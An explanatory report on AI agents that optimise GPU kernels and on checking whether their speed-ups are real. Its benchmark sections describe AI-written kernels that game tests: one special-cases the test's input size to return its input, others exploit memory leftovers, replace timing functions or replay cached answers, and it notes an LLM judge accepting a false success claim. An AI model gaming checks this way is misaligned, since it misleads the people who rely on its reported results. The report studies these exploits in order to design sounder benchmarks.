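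For the attention kernel, the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions.

The biggest single improvement came from changing the step that rescales the partial output when the running maximum rises. Earlier versions checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check forced groups of threads to wait for one another. Version 20 always rescales, multiplying by 1 when the maximum has not changed. This takes more arithmetic but removes the waiting, and it also allowed a faster memory instruction. Throughput rose by 8.1% in non-causal attention, where every token can attend to every other, and by 1.6% in causal attention, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models.

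On the causal cases used for scoring during the search, the finished kernel's gains ranged from 0.4% to 3.5% over cuDNN and from 5.0% to 10.5% over FlashAttention-4. Chen and colleagues then tested 80 combinations of text length, batch size and attention type, most of which the search had not used. The average gain over FlashAttention-4 fell to 3.0%, while the average over cuDNN rose to 10.0%. The improvement therefore carries over to new cases, but its size depends heavily on the baseline and the mix of cases.

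The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several sets of queries share the same keys and values. The adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. A long search can therefore be useful beyond its first kernel, because an agent can quickly reuse its ideas in closely related kernels.

To compare AVO with older search methods, Chen and colleagues gave each method an average of 11.2 hours per task on one H100. On three attention tasks, AVO's kernels beat those of K-Search, the strongest of the older methods, by 33%, 39% and 22%, or about 31% on average. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse. Chen and colleagues do not say which language models the older methods used, so part of AVO's lead may come from using a stronger model. On one of the three tasks, AVO's kernel was faster than the human experts'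 reference implementation in only 10.5% of cases.

AVO also includes a supervisor that reviews the whole search and suggests new directions when the agent stalls or repeats itself. In 24-hour tests on two kernels, Chen and colleagues removed either the supervisor or the reference material. Without the supervisor, the resulting kernels took 88% and 48% longer to run. Without the reference material, they took 2% and 14% longer.

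AVO's attention search developed a single line of versions, which is simple but can trap the agent in one design. In a preliminary experiment, eight searches exchanged their kernels every four hours. Their best kernels took 4% to 13% less time to run than the best from eight separate searches given the same length of time.

### Knowing when to stop

A search can stop when it reaches a target, runs out of budget or is stopped by a person who decides it is no longer making progress. It is hard to tell when progress has ended. AVO's five largest gains came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33, with long plateaus in between, so someone who stopped at the first plateau would have missed most of them. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program typically appeared about halfway through on the programming tasks and three quarters of the way through on the mathematical ones.

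Other plateaus never end. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) describes Arsenal, an autonomous agent built to write an attention kernel for NVIDIA's H200, a Hopper-generation chip. The kernel had to match the speed of FlashAttention-3, the version written for Hopper, in 26 test cases without using NVIDIA's libraries. Arsenal gave its language model summaries of timing data, extracts from manuals, hints from other kernels and notes on past attempts. A controlling program chose which of 16 optimisations to try next.

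After 62 hours and $660 of model use, Arsenal's best kernel ran at 0.50× the speed of FlashAttention-3 (0.48× according to a table in the paper). All the progress came in the first 35 of 133 steps. The kernel that Arsenal finally ranked first was identical to an earlier one, and it ranked first because one of 54 timings of the same code happened to come out fast.

Almost every candidate was correct, which Oliaro and colleagues take as a sign that the agent never took risks. Arsenal accepted a new kernel only if it ran faster on the slowest test case, so it could not pursue a redesign that would be slower at first. Its notes also recorded one hardware limit as definitive, although FlashAttention-3 does not run into it. Each step began a new session, which received such conclusions without the reasoning behind them.

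### KernelSeek: short questions to the agent

The same group's second system, KernelSeek, removes most of this machinery. It consists of a general coding agent, an evaluator and short questions from a person when the agent stalls or reports reaching a limit. On the same 26 cases, it reached 1.13× the speed of FlashAttention-3. It matched or beat FlashAttention-3 in 22 of them and ran at 0.87× its speed in the worst case.

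The person asked the agent for measurements and did not suggest solutions. When the kernel's average was 0.44×, the person asked which cases were pulling it down. The agent found that three groups of cases were still running on a slow backup kernel, and fixing this raised the average to 0.96× within four hours. Later, when the agent said it had reached a genuine limit, the person asked why FlashAttention-3 could be faster under the same rules. The agent looked outside the kernel and found an unnecessary step that took 2 to 5 microseconds on every call. Removing it helped raise the average from 1.02× to 1.13×. Arsenal's diagnostic tools could not have found this step because they all examined only the kernel.

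KernelSeek also has a stricter stopping rule. When the agent tries to finish, software can check whether the kernel meets the target in every test case and, if it doesn't, send the agent back with a list of what is missing. The target covers every case because an agent can raise an average by improving only the easy ones. The check should be a calculation where possible, because when the team used a language model as the judge, it accepted a false claim of success.

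The comparison does not prove that questions are better than tools. Each system ran only once, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a similar set of cases. A computer systems expert also decided what to ask KernelSeek, while Arsenal was designed to run without human guidance. Oliaro and colleagues have written a list of 101 general questions that an agent could ask itself, but they have not yet tested whether the list can replace the expert.

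Autonomous search can succeed, despite Arsenal's failure. AVO also worked alone, and it beat the best existing attention kernels on Blackwell. Its agent kept a continuous memory of its work and chose its own directions, whereas Arsenal's model started afresh at each step and chose from a menu. AVO's supervisor and KernelSeek's questions both redirect a stalled agent, and both teams found that this helped more than additional reference material.

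### The finished kernels and their cost

The group then built full attention kernels for Hopper and Blackwell. Both gave correct results in every case they support. The table shows the average speed-up over three baselines: the original kernel (FlashAttention-3 on Hopper and FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell), the fastest open-source kernel for each case, and the fastest kernel of any kind, including NVIDIA's closed-source cuDNN.

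| Chip | Cases compared | Original kernel | Fastest open-source | Fastest available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H200) | 182 | 1.16× | 1.16× | 1.10× |
| Blackwell (B200) | 124 | 1.46× | 1.39× | 1.07× |

The last column matters most to someone who already uses the best kernel for each case. It corresponds to average time savings of about 9% on Hopper and 7% on Blackwell, but the results varied widely. On Blackwell, the new kernel matched or beat the best alternative in 63 of the 124 cases and was slower in the other 61. Some of the largest gains came from very short calls, where much of the time goes into starting the kernel rather than running it. Neither kernel covers the backward pass, so they speed up only part of the attention work in training.

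People wrote none of the kernel code, but they sent the agents 162 messages over 16 sessions between June and August 2026. The agents made about 11,500 tool calls (such as running a test or reading a file), roughly 71 per message.

| Search | Length | Amount of searching | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, tiling rule | days | not stated | not stated |
| ShinkaEvolve, expert balancing | about 5 hours | 100 rounds | under $15 |
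| AVO, attention | 7 days | over 500 directions | not stated |
| Arsenal, attention in 26 cases | 62 hours | 133 steps | $660 |
| KernelSeek, same 26 cases | 41 active hours | 40 human messages | records incomplete |

The $660 for Arsenal covers only the language model, but Arsenal also timed its candidates on four GPUs. Assuming the team reserved all four for the full 62 hours at $3 per GPU-hour, the hardware cost about another $740. Engineers' time is extra and may be the largest cost of a search like KernelSeek's, but Oliaro and colleagues count the messages, not the hours people spent on them.

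## Checking that a speed-up is real

Flawed evaluators gave high scores to some of the faulty programs in the previous section, such as the one that left out part of the data it was meant to copy. The researchers noticed, but a reader who sees only a headline speed-up cannot spot such faults without knowing how the team tested its program. The errors found in published results suggest five checks:

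1. Time the new kernel against the fastest existing program for the same job, with the chip's fast modes switched on.
2. Compare its answers with those of a trusted program on inputs the search never saw, including negative, very large and very small numbers.
3. Use input sizes that occur in real models, and more than one of them.
4. Measure peak memory as well as time.
5. Calculate the least time the chip could need, and investigate any result below it.

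The attention kernels from AVO and KernelSeek pass the first check, because their developers timed them against FlashAttention and cuDNN. Many other reported speed-ups are measured against PyTorch at its default settings, which is easier to beat.

### KernelBench and its stricter version

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* is the usual test of AI-written kernels. Each of its 250 tasks gives a language model a piece of PyTorch code to replace with a kernel that produces the same answers in less time. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, which a good kernel would fuse. Level 3 has 50 complete models, mostly older designs. The standard test uses one input size per task, fills the inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1, and measures speed against PyTorch's default settings.

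*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) kept the tasks but changed the baseline and the inputs. It tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI on NVIDIA's H200. Each model wrote five kernels per task, without seeing error messages or timings, and the fastest correct one counted.

The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43× PyTorch's speed under the standard rules but 0.88× under the stricter ones, so an apparent 30% cut in running time became a 14% increase. These averages are geometric means, so a 2× result and a 0.5× result cancel out, and they cover only the tasks that the model solved. Under the stricter rules, none of the seven models averaged more than 1× at any level. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and a developer could use its kernels for those tasks and PyTorch for the rest.

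The new baseline uses the chip's Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices at once. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to use them for ordinary four-byte numbers by rounding the inputs slightly, a mode called TF32. TF32 can make a large multiplication up to eight times as fast, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's baseline left it off. Suppose a multiplication takes 8 milliseconds without TF32 and 1 millisecond with it. A generated kernel that takes 1.25 milliseconds would score 6.4× against the baseline without TF32, but 0.8× against the one with it.

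The second change required every kernel to give correct results on four versions of the inputs: the original numbers, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

### Splitting the drop between the two causes

On Level 1, the hidden inputs lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90×. On Level 2, the baseline lowered the average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden inputs lowered it to 0.85×. On a logarithmic scale, which makes successive factors additive, the baseline accounts for about 60% of the drop on Level 1, 95% on Level 2, and roughly four fifths across both levels.

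Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks that each change affected. They counted a task as affected by the baseline change if at least one model's speed-up fell by half or more, and as affected by the hidden inputs if at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a new one.

| Level | Tasks | Baseline only | Hidden inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single operations | 100 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
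| 2, chains | 100 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3, complete models | 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |

TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplications and convolutions (a related operation common in image models), which take up most of the running time in most chains of operations. Level 1 includes many simple operations that use neither, and those are also the easiest to fake.

The 0.88× figure may be too low. Zhang and colleagues kept KernelBench's standard prompt, and they acknowledge that the new baseline penalises kernels that use cuBLAS for matrix multiplication. In one task, GPT-5.5's kernel did this and fused the four steps that follow, but ran at 0.21× PyTorch's speed. Even if the fusion had saved no time, the kernel would have run at close to 1×, so its multiplication probably ran without TF32 while the baseline's ran with it.

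Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by repeating the test in BF16, a two-byte format for which PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.90× on Level 1, 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3, and its kernel for the task above reached 1.70×. With faster multiplication, moving data between the steps takes up more of the total time, so fusing saves more. However, GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of Level 2 tasks, down from 99%. Both experiments also ran PyTorch without its compiler, which would have provided some of these gains automatically.

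### The kernel that returned its input

The highest score in the whole test, 374×, went to a GPT-5.5 kernel that returned its input unchanged. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. All the standard test inputs were positive, so the right answer was always the input itself. The kernel skipped the computation only when the input had exactly the test's dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216. It ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size, so testing it on more sizes would not have exposed it. Negative inputs at the original size did expose it, because the kernel returned −0.5 for an input of −0.5, when the right answer was 0.

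Checking against the hardware limit would have exposed it too. The input holds 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each. Reading them all and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second. For a real ReLU kernel to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch, PyTorch would have had to take at least a second on this task.

Testing on hidden inputs also catches unintentional errors. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated the spread of a set of numbers by subtracting one large quantity from another that was nearly equal. Its error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large, because rounding had removed most of the significant digits.

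Some flaws are in the task itself, so changing the inputs cannot reveal them. One KernelBench task replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative one, so its answer is always zero. A kernel that simply fills the output with zeros passes the correctness check and runs very fast, but it is useless. Zhang and colleagues removed three such tasks, which could yield reported speed-ups of 30× to 200×. They also had two language models read the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after these checks. This and a manual review uncovered four more shortcuts.

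### Input sizes and memory

KernelBench-Verified still tests each kernel on a single input size. Zhang and colleagues argue that writing a kernel for a known size is a legitimate optimisation, which is true for a program that always uses that size. In a language model, though, input sizes change with the length of the text and the number of requests the chip handles at once.

Very small inputs also distort the measurement, because starting a kernel can take longer than running it. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) enlarged the inputs of ten KernelBench tasks to make start-up time negligible.

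A kernel can also run faster by using more memory, which matters because a model that no longer fits on the chip cannot run. In KernelBench-Verified, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. GPT-5.5 saved memory on 82% of the single operations but on only 36% of the complete models. Some kernels used more memory and were also slower. Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that cuBLAS already handles with almost no overhead. Peak memory rose by 81%, and the program ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed.

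### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of this kind came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system translated PyTorch code into kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and then searched for faster versions. The company said it could deliver speed-ups of 10× to 100× over plain PyTorch. The original report called the accompanying archive of kernels "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

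Outsiders could not reproduce the speed-ups that Sakana AI claimed for its "AI CUDA Engineer". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that "the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". The exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision of the benchmark by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists an exploit of this type, in which a kernel that writes nothing can pass if the memory reserved for its output still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation.

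Seven months later the Sakana team published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran their newer system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's Levels 1 and 2. Its average speed-up was 3.13×, which fell to 1.49× once they excluded the flawed tasks. Some kernels had gained 50× to 120× from loopholes alone. The new benchmark varies the starting values and input configurations, times kernels in several ways and includes the backward pass. On its tasks the system achieved speed-ups of up to 2.5× in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass, though the baseline was still PyTorch running one operation at a time.

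Other researchers still treat the archive with caution. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare their system with the archive's roughly 30,000 kernels on 59 tasks. For each task, they took the fastest kernel marked correct and reviewed its code. If the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest.

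### Do agents do better than single attempts?

The main reply to KernelBench-Verified is that nobody optimises a kernel in one attempt. Engineers compile, measure and revise, as do the agents described in the previous section. Ouyang and colleagues had early evidence in May 2025 that revision helps. They ran five rounds of search on each of their ten tasks, and most of the best kernels appeared in round 4 or 5. In an example with more rounds, a convolution kernel took 7.02 milliseconds at first and 1.37 by round 6, slightly less than PyTorch's 1.41. But the PyTorch baseline was weak because it used four-byte numbers, whereas the new kernel had switched to two-byte numbers and Tensor Cores in round 2, which halved its running time.

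Benchmarks from 2026 test the reply against stronger baselines. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) sets 210 tasks on an A100: 110 operations from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and 50 from cuBLAS. The kernels had to be in Triton, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, and AKO4all is an agent built for kernels.

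| Set-up | Tasks solved | Average speed against the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 41% | 0.70× |
| Five attempts | 57% | 0.68× |
| Claude Code | 87% | 0.78× |
| AKO4all | 83% | 0.97× |

Testing and revising greatly increased the number of correct kernels, but it did not make the average kernel faster than the code it replaced. Each average covers only the tasks that set-up solved, so the speeds are not strictly comparable. The speed-up depended heavily on who wrote the existing code. AKO4all averaged 1.62× on the vLLM operations, 1.00× on PyTorch's and 0.61× on cuBLAS's. It also used 5.2 million tokens per solved task, compared with 1.45 million for Claude Code, partly because it kept optimising after it had a correct kernel.

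Zang and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tasks on chips from six makers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 83% to 96% of the tasks on every chip, but its code's average speed was 0.18× on a chip from an unnamed maker, compared with 0.86× on NVIDIA's. A speed-up measured on one chip therefore needs to be measured again on any other.

Newer models with more time do better. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 350 turns per task on NVIDIA's B200, where a turn is one round of actions such as editing or timing a kernel. The 26 tasks come from software such as vLLM and FlashAttention, and each has an expert kernel for comparison. Without hints, GPT-6-Astra's kernels averaged 1.15× the experts' speed. The other four models scored between 0.50× and 0.59×, including a penalty for the tasks that two of them failed. Given written explanations of the experts' designs, but not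 their code, GPT-6-Astra rose to 1.43× and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.59× to 0.99×.

The same results show how much larger a speed-up can look against a slow baseline. GPT-6-Astra's unaided kernels were about 48 times as fast as the PyTorch code that defines the tasks, but the experts' kernels were already about 42 times as fast. The remaining 1.15× advantage over the experts may also be inflated, because the agents could tune their kernels to the sizes on which the benchmark scored them, while each expert kernel had to handle every size in its task. Even so, the best agent in this test no longer lagged behind experts, which we would not have expected from single attempts in KernelBench-Verified.

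Repeated testing also gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the test. When NVIDIA ran an agent on its own benchmark, it rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total (Lin, Modi and colleagues, *SOL-ExecBench*, 2026). Some kernels replaced the timing function with one that reported shorter times. Others did work that the timer did not measure, or saved the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. The most common violation, in 6.4% of submissions, was calculating with less precision than the task required. Whether this counts as cheating depends partly on the benchmark's rules, since Ouyang and colleagues had explicitly allowed it.

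Zang and colleagues test whether a submission's kernel contributes to its output. They run the submission, replace the kernel with one that does nothing, and run it again. If the output stays the same, the original kernel did not contribute to it.

### Measuring against the chip

A baseline can be weak without anyone noticing, whereas the chip's limits are known. SOL-ExecBench therefore scores kernels against the "speed of light", the least time in which the chip could do the job. A tool called SOLAR calculates this limit from the arithmetic and the data movement, as in the H100 examples above. The 235 tasks come from 124 AI models, most with about 16 input sizes, and the score is:

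score = (baseline − limit) ÷ [(new time − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

In a hypothetical example where the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 60 scores 50 ÷ (10 + 50) = 0.83. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

With PyTorch as the baseline, NVIDIA's agent had a median score of 0.732, meaning it closed about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the chip's speed limit. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from that limit. A kernel that runs ten times as fast as PyTorch can still take more than ten times the chip's minimum time.

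The baseline still influences the score. If PyTorch takes 100 times the limit, a kernel scores 0.92 despite taking 10 times the limit. In such cases, the ratio of running time to the limit is more informative. *SOLAR* (2026) reports that this ratio averages 4.3× for PyTorch on KernelBench's Level 1, 21.6× on Level 2 and 54.6× on Level 3. Achievable speed-ups are smaller than these ratios, because the limit assumes that a program fuses its operations perfectly and runs the chip at its peak rate throughout.

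A result below the limit usually means that the test is faulty or the kernel takes a shortcut, and Lin and colleagues treat it as a reason for an audit. It can also mean that the kernel uses a better algorithm. One D2K-Bench task comes from Muon, a training method that repeatedly updates 4,096 by 11,008 matrices. The experts' version does most of the updates on a smaller square matrix and applies the combined result to the large one only twice. This takes less arithmetic than the PyTorch code from which SOLAR derives the limit, so a legitimate kernel can run faster than the limit.

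The score can then rank the best kernel worst. For example, with an assumed limit of 50 microseconds, a baseline of 55 and a kernel that takes 40, the score is 5 ÷ (−10 + 5) = −1. Li and colleagues saw negative scores like this for three models and left the measure out of their results.

### From the test bench to a working model

Kernels that pass tests in isolation can still fail inside a real program. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five agents rewrite kernels from 11 models, including language models, image generators and a protein-structure predictor. They compared the results with the kernels that developers already use in production. To get realistic input sizes, they recorded 12.4 million calls from real runs and selected up to five cases per operation. Four of the agents achieved average kernel speed-ups of 1.6× to 6.6×, depending on the level.

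The team then put each agent's winning kernels into the full models. Only 22 of 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Many kernels conflicted with PyTorch's compiler or crashed on sizes that the separate tests had not included. One set passed every kernel test but made an image generator produce only texture.

After the team removed the faulty kernels, the agents' average speed-ups across the models ranged from 0.96× to 1.25×. Errors explain only part of the drop, because speeding up a kernel saves little time overall if that kernel accounts for little of the model's running time.

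Tests on individual kernels also ranked the agents wrongly. In those tests, Claude Code did at least as well as KDA, which runs the same Claude model with added planning and review. But when the kernels were tested in 11 full models, KDA had a working set for all of them and Claude Code for only 6. The largest speed-up was 2.2×, on a model that detects objects in images. Language models stayed within 6% of their existing speed, which already relied on production kernels heavily optimised by experts.

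## From a faster component to a faster system

In the FastKernels tests, much faster kernels barely changed the speed of the language models that used them. How much a faster kernel speeds up the whole system depends mostly on the kernel's original share of the running time.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and engineers still use it to estimate the effect of an optimisation. If a component takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, then

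total time saving = f × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

If a component takes up 20% of a system's running time and becomes twice as fast, it saves half of its own time, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the total. The whole system then runs 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as fast.

| Component's share of running time | Saving at 1.23× | At 2× | At 10× | If it took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
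| 20% | 3.7% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 80% | 15% | 40% | 72% | 80% |

Speeding up a component cannot save more than that component's share of the total running time, so a small speedup to a component that takes up most of the time can save more than a large speedup to a minor one. For example, making a component that takes up 80% of the time 5% faster saves 3.8% of the total, while making one that takes up 4% ten times as fast saves 3.6%.

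The formula assumes that the rest of the system does not change and that nothing else runs at the same time as the component. Suppose a chip computes for 8 milliseconds while it waits 10 milliseconds for data from other chips. The step takes 10 milliseconds, and halving the computation to 4 milliseconds does not shorten it. Therefore, f should include only the time when the rest of the system has to wait for the component.

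### The tiling rule in Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A 1.23× speed-up saves 18.7% of the kernel's time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time (1% ÷ 18.7%). If "23% faster" meant that the kernel took 23% less time, its share was about 4%. Reducing the kernel's time to zero would therefore have shortened training by at most about 5%.

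These shares are approximate because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel took up between 2.7% and 8% of training time. The 23% is also an average, and the speedup may have been larger or smaller for the matrix shapes most common in training.

A share of 5% is low, given that matrix multiplication and attention took 64% of the time in the training run that Agarwal and colleagues profiled. Most of Gemini's multiplications presumably run in other kernels. An equally good rule that applied to 60% of training time would have saved 11% of the total.

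Google DeepMind compared the new rule with a strong baseline, a rule that its own experts had designed and that was already in use. To write a good tiling rule, an engineer has to know which shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles best, how much memory the chip has, how much of that memory neighbouring operations need, and how the compiler will treat the result. AlphaEvolve's search cut the time this takes from several months to days. The search timed its candidates on real TPUs, and the team tested the finished rule on matrix shapes it had kept out of the search. Google then put the rule into production.

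A second speedup of the same size would save slightly less. After the first one, the kernel takes up about 4.4% of the shorter training run, so another 23% speedup would save 0.8% of that run's time.

### Scheduling, attention and circuits

AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres recovers more computing than the tiling rule, because it applies to nearly everything the company runs. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half of its processors are idle, so those processors are stranded. The rule ranks the machines that have room for a job. It first calculates c, the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m, the share of its free memory. The machine's score is then

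score = −(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, although Borg also weighs other objectives. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly.

Take a job that needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 processors but only 20 gigabytes free, so m is 0.8 and the score is −3.53. The job goes to machine A, which keeps 4 processors and 16 gigabytes for later jobs. Machine B would have been left with 4 processors but only 4 gigabytes, too little memory for most jobs.

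Google DeepMind tested the scheduling rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres, where measurements confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The 1% saving in Gemini's training would free as much only if that training took up 70% of Google's computing. However, the rule considers only processors and memory, so the 0.7% doesn't translate directly into more accelerator time for AI.

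The attention speedup is larger but applies more narrowly. AlphaEvolve edited the code that Google's compiler, XLA, had generated for one configuration of a widely used transformer running on GPUs. This made the attention kernel 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs. Google DeepMind does not report using the code in production, but says the result shows that compilers could adopt such optimisations.

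When several components change, their savings add up. If the kernel takes 25% of the model's running time and the surrounding steps another 5%, the kernel saves 0.25 × 24.2% = 6.05% of the total and the surrounding steps save 0.05 × 13% = 0.65%. The model then runs in 6.7% less time. That would be several times the saving from the tiling rule, but only for models that use this configuration.

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. The circuit is part of the unit that multiplies matrices, so in principle every model run on the chip could benefit. But the design tools that Google runs later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would have had it anyway, and AlphaEvolve only found it earlier.

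### One year later

In May 2026 Google DeepMind published a list of results from AlphaEvolve's first year. It covers fields from genomics to power grids, and many of the improvements are in accuracy. The table shows the results that concern computing speed, chips or software, and whether each bears on AI training or inference (running a trained model).

| Result | Reported gain | AI training or inference? |
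|---|---|---|
| Klarna, a large transformer | training speed doubled | training |
| Schrödinger, models of forces between atoms | about 4× | both |
| Google, design of the next TPUs | no speed figure | indirectly, through the chip |
| Google, rules for what to keep in a cache | two days' work instead of months | not specified |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less data written per request | no |
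| Google, compiler strategies | programs take up nearly 9% less storage | no |
| Substrate, simulation of chip manufacturing | "multi-fold" speed-up | no |

The clearest result for AI training comes from Klarna, a payments company, which used AlphaEvolve to double the speed of a whole training pipeline. This halved the running time, which is 50 times the saving from the tiling rule. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers, who say that AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites", and that the quality of the model also improved.

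AlphaEvolve achieved Klarna's 2× gain by changing the model's design, whereas Gemini's 1% gain came from a tiling rule that left the model's calculations unchanged. Klarna's gain was also measured against its own earlier pipeline, which experts had probably worked on less than Gemini's. A developer with a similarly untuned pipeline might hope for a similar gain, but couldn't simply install Klarna's new design as it could a faster library kernel.

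The Schrödinger figure has a similar limitation. The company sells software for discovering drugs and materials, and its models predict the forces between atoms. A fourfold speed-up lets chemists screen many more molecules, but it doesn't make language models cheaper to train.

Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also describe work on NVIDIA's AI Configurator, which predicts how fast a model will run under different settings so that its operator can choose the best ones. The tool used to multiply every estimate by a correction factor of 0.8. A company called Pebble used AlphaEvolve to replace that factor with a formula that depends on the workload, and the prediction error fell by 56%. The gain in speed depends on how often the old predictions led operators to choose poor settings, and many of those choices could stay the same even with the smaller error.

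### Rules inside compilers

An improvement to a compiler can affect every program compiled with it, so even a small improvement could be valuable. Compilers rely on many rules of thumb, including one for when to inline a function, which means copying its code into the place that calls it. Inlining avoids the overhead of a call but can make the program larger.

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a talk to developers of the LLVM compiler project, describes using AlphaEvolve to write such rules. The best results were for program size. After a day and a half of searching, a rule built from a fixed list of measurements made one of Google's internal search programs 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. When AlphaEvolve could write the whole rule freely, the program was 5.23% smaller. The new rule was 143 lines long, compared with 2,115 for the human-written one.

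The size reduction averaged 8.79% across more than ten of Google's production programs. This is probably the "nearly 9%" in the May 2026 update. A neural network that Google trained for the same job about two years earlier achieved 8.52%, so AlphaEvolve's main advantage was readable code that engineers can maintain without retraining a model.

AlphaEvolve roughly matched human-written rules on running speed but did not beat them. Its first inlining rule made Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, 33% slower than the existing rule did, and its final one was still 0.2% slower. The team also searched for a rule to decide which values get priority for a processor's fastest storage. The first version slowed Google Search by 0.55% compared with the existing rule, and the final version by 0.15%. Program size is easier to optimise because the evaluator can measure it exactly, whereas timings vary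 from run to run and take longer to collect.

The results closest to AI came from XLA, the compiler that also produced the attention code above. A rule for simplifying a model's calculations did 7% better than the manual rules, but that figure is a formula's estimate, not a measurement from a running model. A rule for splitting models across many TPUs would have placed fourth among 20 teams in a past Google contest. At the time of the talk, the team had not tested either rule in the complete compiler, so neither result can yet be used in Amdahl's formula.

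### Specialised kernels and the share they cover

A general kernel has to handle every input size, so a kernel written for a single size can often beat it. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin, describes Proteus, an agent system that the data company Databricks built to write such specialised kernels. On NVIDIA's B200, its kernels for parts of the language model Qwen 3.5 122B were 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best versions in vLLM, which is used in production and is a much harder baseline to beat than plain PyTorch. But these figures are for individual kernels, and Databricks gives none for the whole model.

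Databricks describes the development of only one kernel in detail, and that kernel's speedup was below the headline range. The kernel updates the model's running summary of the text each time the model produces a token. The existing version took 0.025 milliseconds and the fastest new one took 0.018, a speedup of about 1.4×. The largest speedup for any single input size was 1.6×, for batches of four requests. Proteus processed the data for that case in blocks that suit its dimensions, and Databricks describes the result as safe for that size, not as a general replacement.

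Specialisation thus raises s but lowers f, because the kernel helps only when its own input size comes up. If an operation takes up 10% of a model's running time, a new kernel that is 1.6 times as fast at every size saves 3.8% of the total. If batches of four account for a quarter of the operation's time, a kernel with the same speedup at only that size saves 0.9%. Covering the other sizes takes more kernels, which Databricks found easier to write than to verify. Each one needs repeated checks and timings on real GPUs, so the system could progress only as fast as it could verify its kernels.

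Increasing the speed-up also brings diminishing returns. With the same assumed share of 10%, a speed-up of 1.8× saves 4.4% of the total, while one of 5.2×, nearly three times as large, saves only 8.1%.

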